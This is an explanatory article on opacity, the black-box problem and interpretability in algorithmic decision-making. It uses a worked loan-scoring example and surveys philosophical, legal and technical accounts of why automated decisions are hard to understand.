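# Opacity, the black-box problem, interpretability and inscrutability in algorithmic decision-making

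## What happens in an automated decision, and what can people fail to know about it?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores and recommendations that employees and officials then act on. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to assess benefit claims. The people affected often cannot find out why a decision went against them, and sometimes neither can the staff who run the system. Writers in philosophy, computer science, law and the social sciences discuss this problem in terms of opacity, black boxes, interpretability and inscrutability. Many treat these terms as synonyms, although they refer to different gaps in people's knowledge.

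The gaps are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose that Ana applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's computer works out a score:

score = 2 × yearly income in thousands + 0.5 × months at current address − 20 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. Ana earns 30,000 a year, has lived at her address for 24 months and has missed one payment. These facts give her a score of 60 + 12 − 20 = 52, so the bank refuses her. The numbers are invented and real lenders usually look at more than three facts, but the steps are the same.

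### From past loans to a letter

Income, months at address and missed payments are the *features* of this system, the measured properties of an applicant used in the calculation. People have to choose features and often construct them. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an interview study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes data scientists who "splice and dice" records of borrowers' behaviour into finer variables, for instance by breaking up an account's inflows and outflows and linking them to local habits. One of them spoke of "cool tricks" that depended on checks by hand. Choosing features also involves ethical judgement. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which builds two credit scorecards as illustrations, discards the applicant's age and number of dependants before any calculation starts.

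The numbers 2, 0.5 and −20 are the system's *parameters*, also known as weights. An analyst could choose them by hand, but in machine learning a *learning procedure* sets them from past cases. Ana's bank would begin with records of earlier borrowers, each listing the three features and whether the person repaid. The procedure starts with some set of weights, compares the resulting scores with what the borrowers did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats these steps until further adjustment barely reduces the errors. This process is called *training*, and it produces the *trained model*, which in Ana's case is a formula short enough to fit on a card.

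The learning procedure and the trained model are separate, and a person can know one without the other. A clerk who holds the card can compute Ana's score without knowing where the −20 came from. The engineer who wrote the learning procedure cannot say what weights it will produce until it has run on the bank's records. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but do not typically decide the parameters' final values.

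*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* uses two illustrative scorecards to show how much of the work a machine can take over. Each model is trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%, which covers borrowers not used in training. For one scorecard, an automatic routine selects the features. At each step it adds the feature that most improves a standard measure of how well the model ranks cases, and it stops when the best remaining feature would improve that measure by less than 0.002. For the other scorecard, people group the values of each feature by hand and discard any feature whose groupings make no intuitive sense to them. The finished scorecards may look much alike, but only for the second has anyone checked whether each line makes sense. A final step converts the statistics into points, with every 20 points doubling the odds that a borrower will repay.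 By the model's estimate, an applicant with 640 points therefore has four times the odds of one with 600.

The bank turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a *threshold*. Ana's 52 leads to a refusal because the bank has set its threshold at 60. With a threshold of 50, the same model would have got her the loan. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) treats the threshold as an expression of the lender's attitude to risk. On the small points card in that paper, where more points mean higher risk, a total of 10 or above corresponds to a risk of over 10% that the borrower will fall seriously behind within two years, and the lender would flag that borrower for closer review. The training data don't determine whether 10% is the right threshold. Someone who wants to know why Ana was turned down may therefore be asking about both the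 model's estimate and the bank's policy.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976, when lenders usually used scorecards and other simple formulas; they have since begun to use more complex models too. Ana's notice might list her missed payment or just as well her income, since all three features went into the 52, and choosing between them is harder than it looks.

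### Neural networks

Many current systems use a *neural network*, a model made of small calculating units, or neurons, in successive layers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a neuron that receives three feature values, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get −2.0. The neuron then applies an *activation function*, in this case the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of −2.0 is about 0.12, which the neuron passes to the next layer.

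Up to the activation function, this is the same kind of arithmetic as Ana's score, a weighted sum of three features. But in a network, the 0.12 is only one of many inputs to the next layer of neurons, whose outputs feed further neurons, and a large network can have billions of weights. Google describes backpropagation, the training procedure, as a two-step cycle repeated many times. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. In the backward pass, the procedure works back from the errors through the layers and adjusts each weight a little.

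In Ana's formula, the weight −20 means that a missed payment always lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, as much as 10,000 of yearly income raises it. A single weight deep inside a network can't be interpreted this way, because its effect depends on the activity of the other neurons, and a rise in one feature may help one applicant and hurt another. Developers can usually look up every weight, but Zednik remarks that they are often the first to ask for further explanation of what their system does.

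Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, separate systems along these lines:

- In *hand-coded* systems, people write the rules. Florida's ACCESS platform for deciding who is eligible for public benefits is an example.
- In *glass-box* systems, a procedure learns the rules from data, and experts can still inspect them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a weighted formula whose weights auditors can read.
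- In *black-box* systems, the learned rules resist inspection even by experts. Rystrøm and colleagues' example is a system for screening résumés that Amazon abandoned. It marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or sports, and no single rule in it contained the bias.

Ana's formula would count as hand-coded if an analyst made up the weights and as glass-box if a procedure learned them. The card would look the same either way, so a reader could not tell which it was.

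### The people around the system

What a person needs to know about a system depends on their role. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles, and Zednik uses their list to work out what each person involved with a loan-scoring system needs to know.

| Role | In Ana's case | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator, or developer | Engineers at the bank or at an outside software firm | Which quantities inside the model drive its output, in order to repair or improve it |
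| Operator | The clerk who enters Ana's details and reads off the score | What to enter and in what form, for example whether a date of birth starts with the year |
| Executor | The employee who decides on the loan | What a given score means in terms of risk |
| Decision subject | Ana | Which factors counted against her |
| Data subject | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the model | Which of their personal data the bank holds |
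| Examiner | A regulator, auditor or ombudsman | Whether the model discriminates, for example by linking a foreign birthplace to high risk |

One person can hold several roles, and the boundaries between roles vary by organisation. Tomsett and colleagues count the bank's senior staff as the executors because they decide what follows from a score, while the clerk at the counter only passes it on. For Zednik, the executor is a back-office employee who rules on each application. In either case, the person who speaks to Ana may know little more about the decision than she does.

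People in these roles also have conflicting interests. Ana would like to know how to get a better score next time, while the bank may worry that applicants who know the formula will raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. According to Zednik, ignorance of the relevant facts keeps each of these people from doing their part, though he acknowledges that some commentators think this is true only of the developers. The dispute depends partly on what kind of knowledge is meant. A clerk can do the job well without knowing what weights are, but does need to know the order in which to enter dates of birth, because entering them in the wrong order makes the scores worthless.

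### What they may not know

A person may not know that a model exists. According to Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 52% of 4,073 US adults believed that financial companies use AI to approve and reject credit and loan applications, while 16% said they had experienced an automated credit decision. These figures do not directly measure how many people are unaware of such decisions, because many respondents may not have applied for credit recently, and Consumer Reports had told all of them beforehand that financial companies already use AI. But 39% knew of no encounter with AI at a financial company or were unsure, and Consumer Reports thinks people probably encounter it more often than they realise. The survey also found that 74% strongly agreed that companies should tell them when AI is involved. Data subjects are in an even weaker position,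 because a borrower who repaid a loan years ago may have no reason to suspect that the record now helps to set other people's scores.

Someone who knows about the model may not know its inputs. Ana could know that a computer scored her but not that it used the number of months she has lived at her address. This matters most when an input is wrong. If the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer, her correct score is 72 and the bank should have lent to her. But she can only point out the mistake if she learns that the bank counted a missed payment.

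Even the organisation that applies a rule for turning inputs into a score may not know what the rule is. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published a survey of AI use. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, while 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For the outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. The firms were describing themselves, and the sample is modest. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) gives 196 responding firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. The survey also covers AI in general rather than loan scoring, but a bank that buys in its scoring model may be unable to answer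 Ana's questions even if it wants to.

Suppose Ana has the whole formula in front of her. She can check the arithmetic and confirm the 52, but she still does not know why the procedure assigned −20 to a missed payment, or why time at an address, which earns half a point a month, should have anything to do with repaying a loan. Perhaps people who move often have less secure jobs, or perhaps the pattern is an accident of the bank's records. In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a blog post from Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten imagines a credit model that uses the colour of people's socks because impeccable studies show that sock colour is correlated with default. Everyone could follow this rule, but nobody could make sense of it because, Felten suggests, the world the model predicts is itself hard to explain.

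Finally, a person can know the rule and why it predicts well without knowing whether the bank is justified in using it. An examiner who finds that a model scores foreign-born applicants lower has learned how it works, but not whether that is lawful or fair. According to the Princeton CITP post, people who demand an explanation in such a case really want a justification. Judges usually give both at once, because they explain a ruling by giving legal reasons and leave out other causes, such as a bad mood. With a formula, the explanation is easier to separate from the justification. The sum 60 + 12 − 20 fully explains Ana's score of 52 but does not show that she deserved to be refused.

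Opacity is a person's lack of knowledge, whatever the cause, about the parts of a decision process that matter to them. The black-box problem refers to the practical, legal and moral difficulties that, many writers argue, arise when people rely on a system they cannot understand. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Rules are inscrutable when they are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people struggle to understand them even after full disclosure. Authors dispute all four terms. Tomsett and colleagues call interpretability "a woolly concept". Rystrøm and colleagues use "black-box" only for learned models that even experts cannot understand, while other writers apply it to any system whose owner keeps its workings secret. The broader usage could include a formula as short as the one used to turn Ana down.

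## What does it mean to call an algorithm opaque?

People call an algorithm opaque when someone who needs to understand it does not. Sociologists and lawyers have mostly asked what causes this ignorance, while philosophers of science have asked who is ignorant and what exactly they fail to know. The two groups often mean different things by "opaque".

### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

The best-known list of causes of opacity comes from *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which examines systems that classify people or things, such as spam filters and credit scoring. Burrell observes that the people who receive a result rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" the system reached it, and she gives three reasons.

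One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide its method from competitors, or from people who would use it to cheat. If Ana's bank keeps the card with its formula in a locked drawer, only secrecy makes the formula opaque to her, because she could do the sum in a minute if she saw it. The remedy is to disclose the method to the public or, where publication would help spammers and cheats, to an independent auditor who keeps it secret. Whether companies are entitled to such secrecy is a separate dispute.

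Another reason for opacity is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. If a bank published all its software, most of its customers still would not understand it. Burrell's proposed remedy is education. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats illiteracy as one part of a wider problem, users' lack of the capacities they need to question a system successfully.

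The remaining reason is a mismatch between machine learning, which works by mathematical optimisation over very many variables, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Burrell demonstrates this mismatch with two small models, one for handwriting and one for spam.

The handwriting model is a neural network that takes the brightness of each pixel in an image of a digit and outputs a number from 0 to 9. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other. Burrell displays the weights of the hidden layer, the neurons between input and output, as pictures. The network usually gets the digit right, but the hidden layer does not split the task into loops, bars or other parts that a person would pick out.

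The spam filter assigns a weight to each word in a long list and adds up the weights of those that occur in an email. Burrell tries it on a version of the Nigerian advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for some help. A human reader recognises this plot, but the filter has no representation of it and classifies the email from the small effects of many ordinary words. Anyone who has the filter can look up the weights, but they do not explain the classification in the way a person would explain why an email is a scam.

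Publication and education don't remove this mismatch, because it affects the engineers too. Burrell's suggestions include avoiding machine learning where understanding is essential, using fewer features, and testing a system from outside by comparing its inputs and outputs. She has doubts about simplification, because a learned model simple enough to follow is in practice "unlikely to be particularly useful". That seems too strong for lending, where companies have used short scorecards for decades.

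A system can be opaque for all these reasons at once. If Ana's bank bought a secret neural network and a court made the supplier publish it, most readers would still lack the skill to read it, and the skilled ones would face the mismatch between the network's mathematics and human reasoning. Selbst and Barocas later extended Burrell's list to include rules that people can follow but cannot make sense of, such as Felten's rule about sock colour.

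The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the word more narrowly in *The Black Box Society* (2015), to mean "remediable incomprehensibility". It results when organisations lock information away, when the law obliges insiders to keep quiet, or when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. On this definition, somebody could always remove the opacity by acting differently. Secrecy fits the definition well, and so does lack of skill, because enough teaching could remedy it. Burrell's mismatch fits only if researchers can find a way round it.

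### Opaque to whom, and when?

Philosophers had a definition of opacity before machine learning became their main concern. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in discussing computer simulations, and others later extended it to neural networks. His definition of 2009 amounts to this:

A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not at that time know every epistemically relevant element of the process.

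"Epistemically" means "with regard to knowledge", and an element is relevant if it bears on what X may justifiably conclude from the process. On the day of the refusal, the scoring of Ana's application is opaque to Ana, who has seen only the letter, but perhaps not to the clerk who holds the card. If the bank sends Ana the card a week later, the scoring may stop being opaque to her, even though the scoring itself has not changed.

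Whether it does stop depends on which elements are relevant. To check the sum, Ana needs the three weights and the three facts about her. To judge whether the bank should rely on the sum, she would also need to know where the −20 came from. Humphreys's definition does not specify which elements are relevant. It is also strict, since one unknown relevant element makes the whole process opaque, and few people know everything relevant about any process. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* avoids this result by adopting Kempt's definition of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine", which allows one system to be more opaque than another.

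Many computer scientists define opacity without reference to a person. According to the philosophers Facchini and Termine, the "received view" in the technical literature is that opacity is intrinsic to machine-learning systems, a by-product of their complexity and of the fact that they do not work with meaningful symbols. But some technical work defines opacity relative to a user. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model semantically opaque to a user if it works with features that mean nothing to that user, and causally opaque if the user cannot understand the causal structure of its decision process. "Months at current address" means something to Ana, but an unlabelled index that a data scientist has computed from her bank statements would not. Even a user who understands the model's causal structure may not know whether it matches causes in the world.

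Humphreys also defines a stronger condition, *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements of the process (quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026). Ana's formula is not essentially opaque to her, because she can read it once she has it. A network with billions of weights might be essentially opaque to every human but not to a creature with a much larger memory. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* holds that core aspects of virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in principle, meaning that perhaps no human is in a position to understand them.

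Such a claim is hard to establish, because experts keep learning more about existing networks. The philosophers Raleigh and Knoks draw on several studies that show this. In one, Hanna and colleagues (2023) examined how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, makes simple comparisons between numbers. When a sentence says that a war began in 1732 and stops before the last two digits of the year it ended, the model tends to supply a number above 32. The researchers traced this behaviour to particular components of the model. Most of GPT-2 remained unexplained, but this small part of it became much less opaque to experts.

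Writers also disagree about what prevents such knowledge. Humphreys at first described opaque processes as too fast for humans to follow. The philosopher Kathleen Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing a program down would not always help either, since checking every step of a long one by hand could take more than a lifetime. Creel identifies the obstacles as size and complexity. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes the ignorance as a practical matter of weighing the value of a result against the effort of monitoring the process that produces it. The post also applies the idea to people, whose minds are often opaque to each other and to themselves. If a loan officer had turned Ana down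 on a hunch, that decision would be opaque too.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek revised the definition in 2018 by changing what X has to know. In their version, quoted in Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), a process is opaque to X at t when X lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the *justification*. An engineer who prints out every weight in a network has a lot of information about the process, but the printout contains no argument for believing the result. The engineer can also be ignorant of many details, such as how the computer stores a number, without weakening the justification.

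Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good grounds for trusting opaque processes. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, if a person S believes p at time t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S has a justification for believing p at t. A bank could therefore trust a lending model's score because past borrowers with similar scores mostly behaved as the model predicted, even if nobody could understand the model.

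Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, doubts that the theory helps much when a system and a human expert disagree, because which is more reliable depends on the group considered. A diagnostic system might beat doctors across a whole population but do worse for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. The theory is also little help to Ana. A good track record may justify the bank's belief about applicants with 52 points, but she can't learn from it which facts about her counted, or whether they should have.

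### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel asks what there is to know about a computer system and finds three separate things. She writes of transparency, which she treats as the opposite of opacity:

- *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Ana has it once she has the card.
- *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write Ana's formula in many languages and in many ways, and the card shows none of this.
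- *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. It would reveal a missed payment wrongly recorded on Ana's file, which neither the formula nor the code would show.

Creel's examples, mostly from science, show how one kind of knowledge can be missing while others are present. Climate models grow over the years as teams add modules for clouds, ice and vegetation. Programmers get the modules to work together by inserting kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory. Although people wrote every line of code, the fixes can alter the algorithm in ways that nobody has worked out, so the model may lack functional transparency.

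Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which mathematical model they wanted, but when they ran it in two standard software packages, the results disagreed. The comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not noticed. This was a failure of structural transparency. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could find such an error by reading the code.

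The same holds for some social biases. US courts use risk scores that draw on a defendant's earlier arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias. According to Creel, an examiner cannot see this in the algorithm or the code and has to know how the authorities collected the data.

These distinctions count against Humphreys's expectation that anyone who can break a process into acceptable steps will thereby understand it as a whole. Creel's counterexample is the neural network. Given the input and weights of a small network, a person could trace every neuron's response and arrive at the output. They would still not know how much each neuron contributed, what rule the steps carry out, or why the network classifies images as well as it does.

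Partial knowledge of how a network works can still be useful. Google researchers generated images that an image-recognition network would class as dumbbells, and many of them showed forearms attached to the weights. The researchers suspected the training data had no pictures of dumbbells without an arm holding them. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, since the images revealed something about the training data, and they allowed the engineers to correct the problem without knowing what each neuron did.

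Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and considers only what baffles skilled people with full access. Her scheme is therefore more detailed where Burrell's has a single category. It also covers cases that Burrell's mismatch does not explain, such as a flipped bit in a telescope, which has nothing to do with high-dimensional optimisation.

### How a model learned and what it learned

Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguishes *how-opacity* from *what-opacity* in models that learn from data. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data. What-opacity concerns the result of those changes, especially the features of the data on which the network's success depends.

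Experiments suggest that researchers can reduce either kind of opacity without affecting the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information each layer of several networks carried about the input and the correct output during training. The layers first gained information about the output and later lost information about the input. The inputs were arbitrary patterns of dots, so the study addressed how-opacity without teaching anyone about a real subject. Later work found that the result depends heavily on the activation function, so it may not hold for every network.

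The physicists Chang and colleagues took the opposite approach in *What is the Machine Learning?* (2018). Their network distinguished simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. They adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to tell the collisions apart, then checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network's performance collapsed. For another, the network kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which particles flew apart, after which it did no better than guessing. They learned what the network's success depended on without studying how training had changed it. A bank could test its own model similarly, by levelling out income in its data and checking whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly.

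Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, draws a related distinction and defines it more exactly. A network is *inference-opaque* if human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts an output y from an input x. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. Søgaard illustrates the distinction with two explanations a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. In Ana's case, the missed payment is the first kind of explanation, and the records of earlier borrowers who missed payments and defaulted are the second.

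Søgaard then asks where the opacity comes from. Writers have blamed at least five properties of neural networks. Removing one would be a poor test of whether it causes opacity, because another could keep the model opaque, just as shortening the sentences in a book on a hard topic would not make it easy to read. Søgaard therefore adds a single property to a small model that everyone finds clear and judges whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough for opacity.

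One of his clear models is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that sorts coloured objects:

- If the object is red, answer 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box.
- If the object is blue, answer 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box.

Anyone can follow this, yet it is *nonlinear*, which means that no weighted sum with a threshold, like Ana's score, can reproduce it. Suppose such a sum gave an object a points for being red and b points for being a cylinder, and output 1 whenever the total reached a threshold T. The red cylinder must reach the threshold, so a + b ≥ T. The blue box must reach it too, but gets no points, so 0 ≥ T. Adding these gives a + b ≥ 2T. But the red box and the blue cylinder must fall short, so a < T and b < T, which gives a + b < 2T, a contradiction. Since a nonlinear model can still be this easy to follow, nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque.

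Søgaard's verdicts on all five properties are as follows.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It uses values on a continuous scale, not only yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce it | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its inner parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
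| Incrementality | Training adjusts it batch by batch, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

If a decision tree had millions of nested conditions, each condition would still be plain, but nobody could keep enough of them in mind to explain the tree's answers in general. The tree need not be training-opaque, because each condition would reflect a statistic of the whole data set that an expert could recompute.

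Continuity does not by itself make an algorithm opaque, because a rule such as "taller than six feet and older than fifteen" uses continuous measurements and is easy to grasp. The argument about instrumentality is that people combine quantities all the time. For example, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A neuron that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than these. It becomes hard to understand only when it combines a great many inputs, so the difficulty again comes from size.

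Incrementality, by contrast, can make even a network with two parameters training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have nudged each parameter in a random order that nobody recorded. But this history doesn't affect inference-opacity. Engineers usually start training from random weights, and by extraordinary luck these could exactly match the weights that another network reached through training. Experts would find the two networks equally hard to understand, because they would be identical. The exception in the table covers procedures that give the same result whatever the order of the examples. Standard statistical methods do this for a weighted sum like Ana's, so an analyst with the bank's records could recompute the −20.

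The weak point of the test is the judgment that a model has become opaque, which Søgaard makes by argument and intuition rather than by trying the models out on experts. When he considers a possible counterexample, such as a long chain of simple nonlinear functions, he attributes the difficulty to the length of the chain, and so to size. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for any property other than size to pass the test. He acknowledges that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, and instead proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. Researchers could test this by giving small models to experts.

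Søgaard and Boge disagree about whether what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks. Boge holds that it is, and links the difficulty of learning from these networks to the fact that their weights don't represent anything in particular. Søgaard replies that meaningless parameters do not make a small model opaque, and that other large learned models are just as hard to follow. If Søgaard is right, a bank that replaced its neural network with another kind of model of the same size would gain little transparency.

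*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes prediction opacity from learning opacity, but suggests that the two are more closely connected. It argues that because training produces the model, a better understanding of training would probably also help to explain the model's predictions. This is compatible with Søgaard's example of the identical networks. They are equally hard to understand, but a record of how one of them developed might still help an expert understand both.

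### Ignorance that experts share

Müller sorts cases of opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could acquire it. In *shallow* opacity, the person affected by the decision does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. Ana is in this position while the card is in the drawer. In *standard* opacity, the experts cannot explain the output either, even after research. In *deep* opacity, nobody could know what the system might do, however carefully its designers worked.

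The idea of deep opacity comes from data protection. Suppose the bank asks Ana for permission to keep her payment records and promises that they are anonymous. Its analysts know what present methods can extract from the records, but they cannot know what future methods will extract or what the records will reveal when somebody combines them with other data. Müller concludes that Ana cannot give informed consent, since nobody can inform her of the main consequences, and that the bank cannot guarantee anonymity. It makes no difference that the bank's formula is simple, because the problem lies in the information the records contain.

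Müller's account of the other two kinds is less convincing. He takes Burrell's general description of opacity to cover only the shallow kind. Her sentence about the recipients of decisions does fit that reading, but the mismatch she then describes also affects engineers. Müller also says that standard opacity is specific to machine learning. Creel's climate models appear to be a counterexample, since experts wrote them by hand and still cannot say exactly which algorithm they carry out.

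### Opacity after an update

Most of these definitions concern one system at one time, but organisations retrain their models as circumstances change. Hatherley argues that retraining creates *update opacity*, where experts who inspect a model cannot say why it now predicts y from an input x when an earlier version predicted z from the same input.

Suppose the bank retrains its model and the weight for a missed payment changes from −20 to −10. Ana applies again with the same three facts and now scores 60 + 12 − 10 = 62, so the bank lends to her. Anyone who compares the old and new scorecards can see that this change reversed the decision, even if they do not know why the weight changed. Retraining a large network might change millions of weights slightly, and comparing the old and new weights would not explain why the decision changed.

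Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. Two hospitals can also get conflicting diagnoses at the same time if each updates its copy of a system with its own patients' data. Updates particularly disadvantage users who have learned when to trust the old version. Bansal and colleagues (2019), whom Hatherley cites, found that updates can make teams of people and machines perform worse until the people adjust.

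Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. After an update it is right in 85, but these include only 72 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9. The new version is more accurate overall, but it fails in eight cases where experienced users had good reason to trust the old one. A high score means fewer such surprises, but it does not show why the remaining ones occur.

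Hatherley classifies update opacity as a subtype of inference-opacity. The formal definition supports this, since experts who knew why each version gave its answer would also know why the answers differed. But Hatherley also describes update opacity more loosely, as users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. This description covers users with no technical training, as well as the question of what in the new data caused the change, which belongs to training-opacity.

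### Rival accounts and separate questions

Several of these schemes can describe a single case without contradiction. Suppose Ana's bank replaces its card with a neural network from a supplier that keeps the weights secret. Burrell's categories explain why Ana knows so little about the network. The first obstacle is the supplier's secrecy, but even if the weights were published, she would still face the problems of skill and mismatch. Creel's categories describe what the supplier's own engineers lack. They may know the code and have full logs of the run in which the network scored Ana, but not know the rule that the network learned. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity, as he notes, divide this functional opacity into ignorance of the finished rule and ignorance of how training produced it.

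The received view that Facchini and Termine describe conflicts with Humphreys's definition, because opacity cannot be both an intrinsic property of a system and a relation to a particular person at a particular time. Søgaard's definitions come close to a compromise. Only "expert humans" count under them, so one can call a network opaque without saying to whom. This suits a study of what makes networks hard to understand, but it is of little use for decision subjects, because Ana's secret formula would be neither inference-opaque nor training-opaque.

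Durán and Formanek also disagree with Humphreys about what a person must know before a process stops being opaque. Someone who knows every relevant fact about how the bank computes its scores, but has no grounds for believing the scores, meets Humphreys's condition but not Durán and Formanek's, at least if the justification counts as separate from the process.

Pasquale and Humphreys differ most over ignorance that can't be remedied. A network that no human could ever understand would be essentially opaque for Humphreys, but Pasquale's definition would exclude it, because that definition covers only incomprehensibility that can be remedied.

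## What is the black-box problem?

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Engineers first used the term for a way of investigating machines. It later became a complaint about machines that affect people's lives, and writers now use it for several different problems.

### From a method to a complaint

*The Black Box*, an online summary of a cybernetics text, gives the example of a faulty, sealed bomb-sight. An engineer who may not open it can still apply voltages to its inputs, record the outputs, and try to deduce what is inside. According to *Building the Black Box* (2020), a history of the term, the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, took this idea from electronic engineers.

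The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined "black box" in the preface to the 1961 edition of his book *Cybernetics* (1948). A black box performs a definite operation on its input, but "we do not necessarily have any information of the structure" behind it. A white box is a device that engineers have built to a known plan. Wiener describes how to imitate a black box with a set of white boxes. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and all the white boxes, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages each product over time. These averages determine how much of each white box to include in a combination that responds to inputs as the black box does, although the two may have entirely different internal structures.

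An engineer could study the computer at Ana's bank in the same way. Suppose it reports only acceptance or refusal. The engineer enters Ana's details repeatedly, raising the income by 1,000 each time, and sees the refusal change to an acceptance at 34,000, where the score is 68 + 12 − 20 = 60. With enough of these tests, the engineer could predict the bank's decisions but still not know whether the computer multiplies and adds or looks up each answer in an enormous table.

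Ana can't run these tests, because she has only one application and one refusal. Her position is closer to the one Frank Pasquale described in *The Black Box Society*, the book that made the term popular. He writes that we can see what enters and leaves such a system but "cannot tell how one becomes the other" (quoted in Longo and Kudina, 2026, *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*). The computer scientist John McCarthy had already called opacity the "disease" of AI systems in 1974. Longo and Kudina observe that the metaphor is now used both to describe people's ignorance and to criticise it as an obstacle to public scrutiny.

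Outsiders can sometimes use the engineers' method. Longo and Kudina mention drivers who have developed tactics for exploiting Uber's surge pricing without seeing its algorithm, although a driver gets many more chances to experiment than a loan applicant. Researchers can also compare outputs in bulk. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points among Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. Such a difference could cost a borrower a great deal of money, but the comparison could not show which company was right.

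### Locked systems and complex ones

Some writers call a system a black box because its owner does not let others see how it works. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box in this sense. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that the documentation for COMPAS indicates the model is not too complex to follow. Other writers use the term for systems that are too complex to understand. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) define black boxes as algorithms that no person or group can survey, which would exclude COMPAS.

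In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) insists on the narrower usage for political reasons. A large language model's weights are hard for anyone to understand, but its training data, hidden instructions and filters on what users type are design decisions that the company could disclose. Keeping them secret is "just a policy decision", and Salvaggio thinks companies benefit when the public confuses this secrecy with the difficulty of understanding the weights. But Salvaggio also recalls that earlier campaigners against black boxes wanted to know what banks were using to automate loan decisions. Under the narrower usage, their original complaint would no longer count as a black-box problem.

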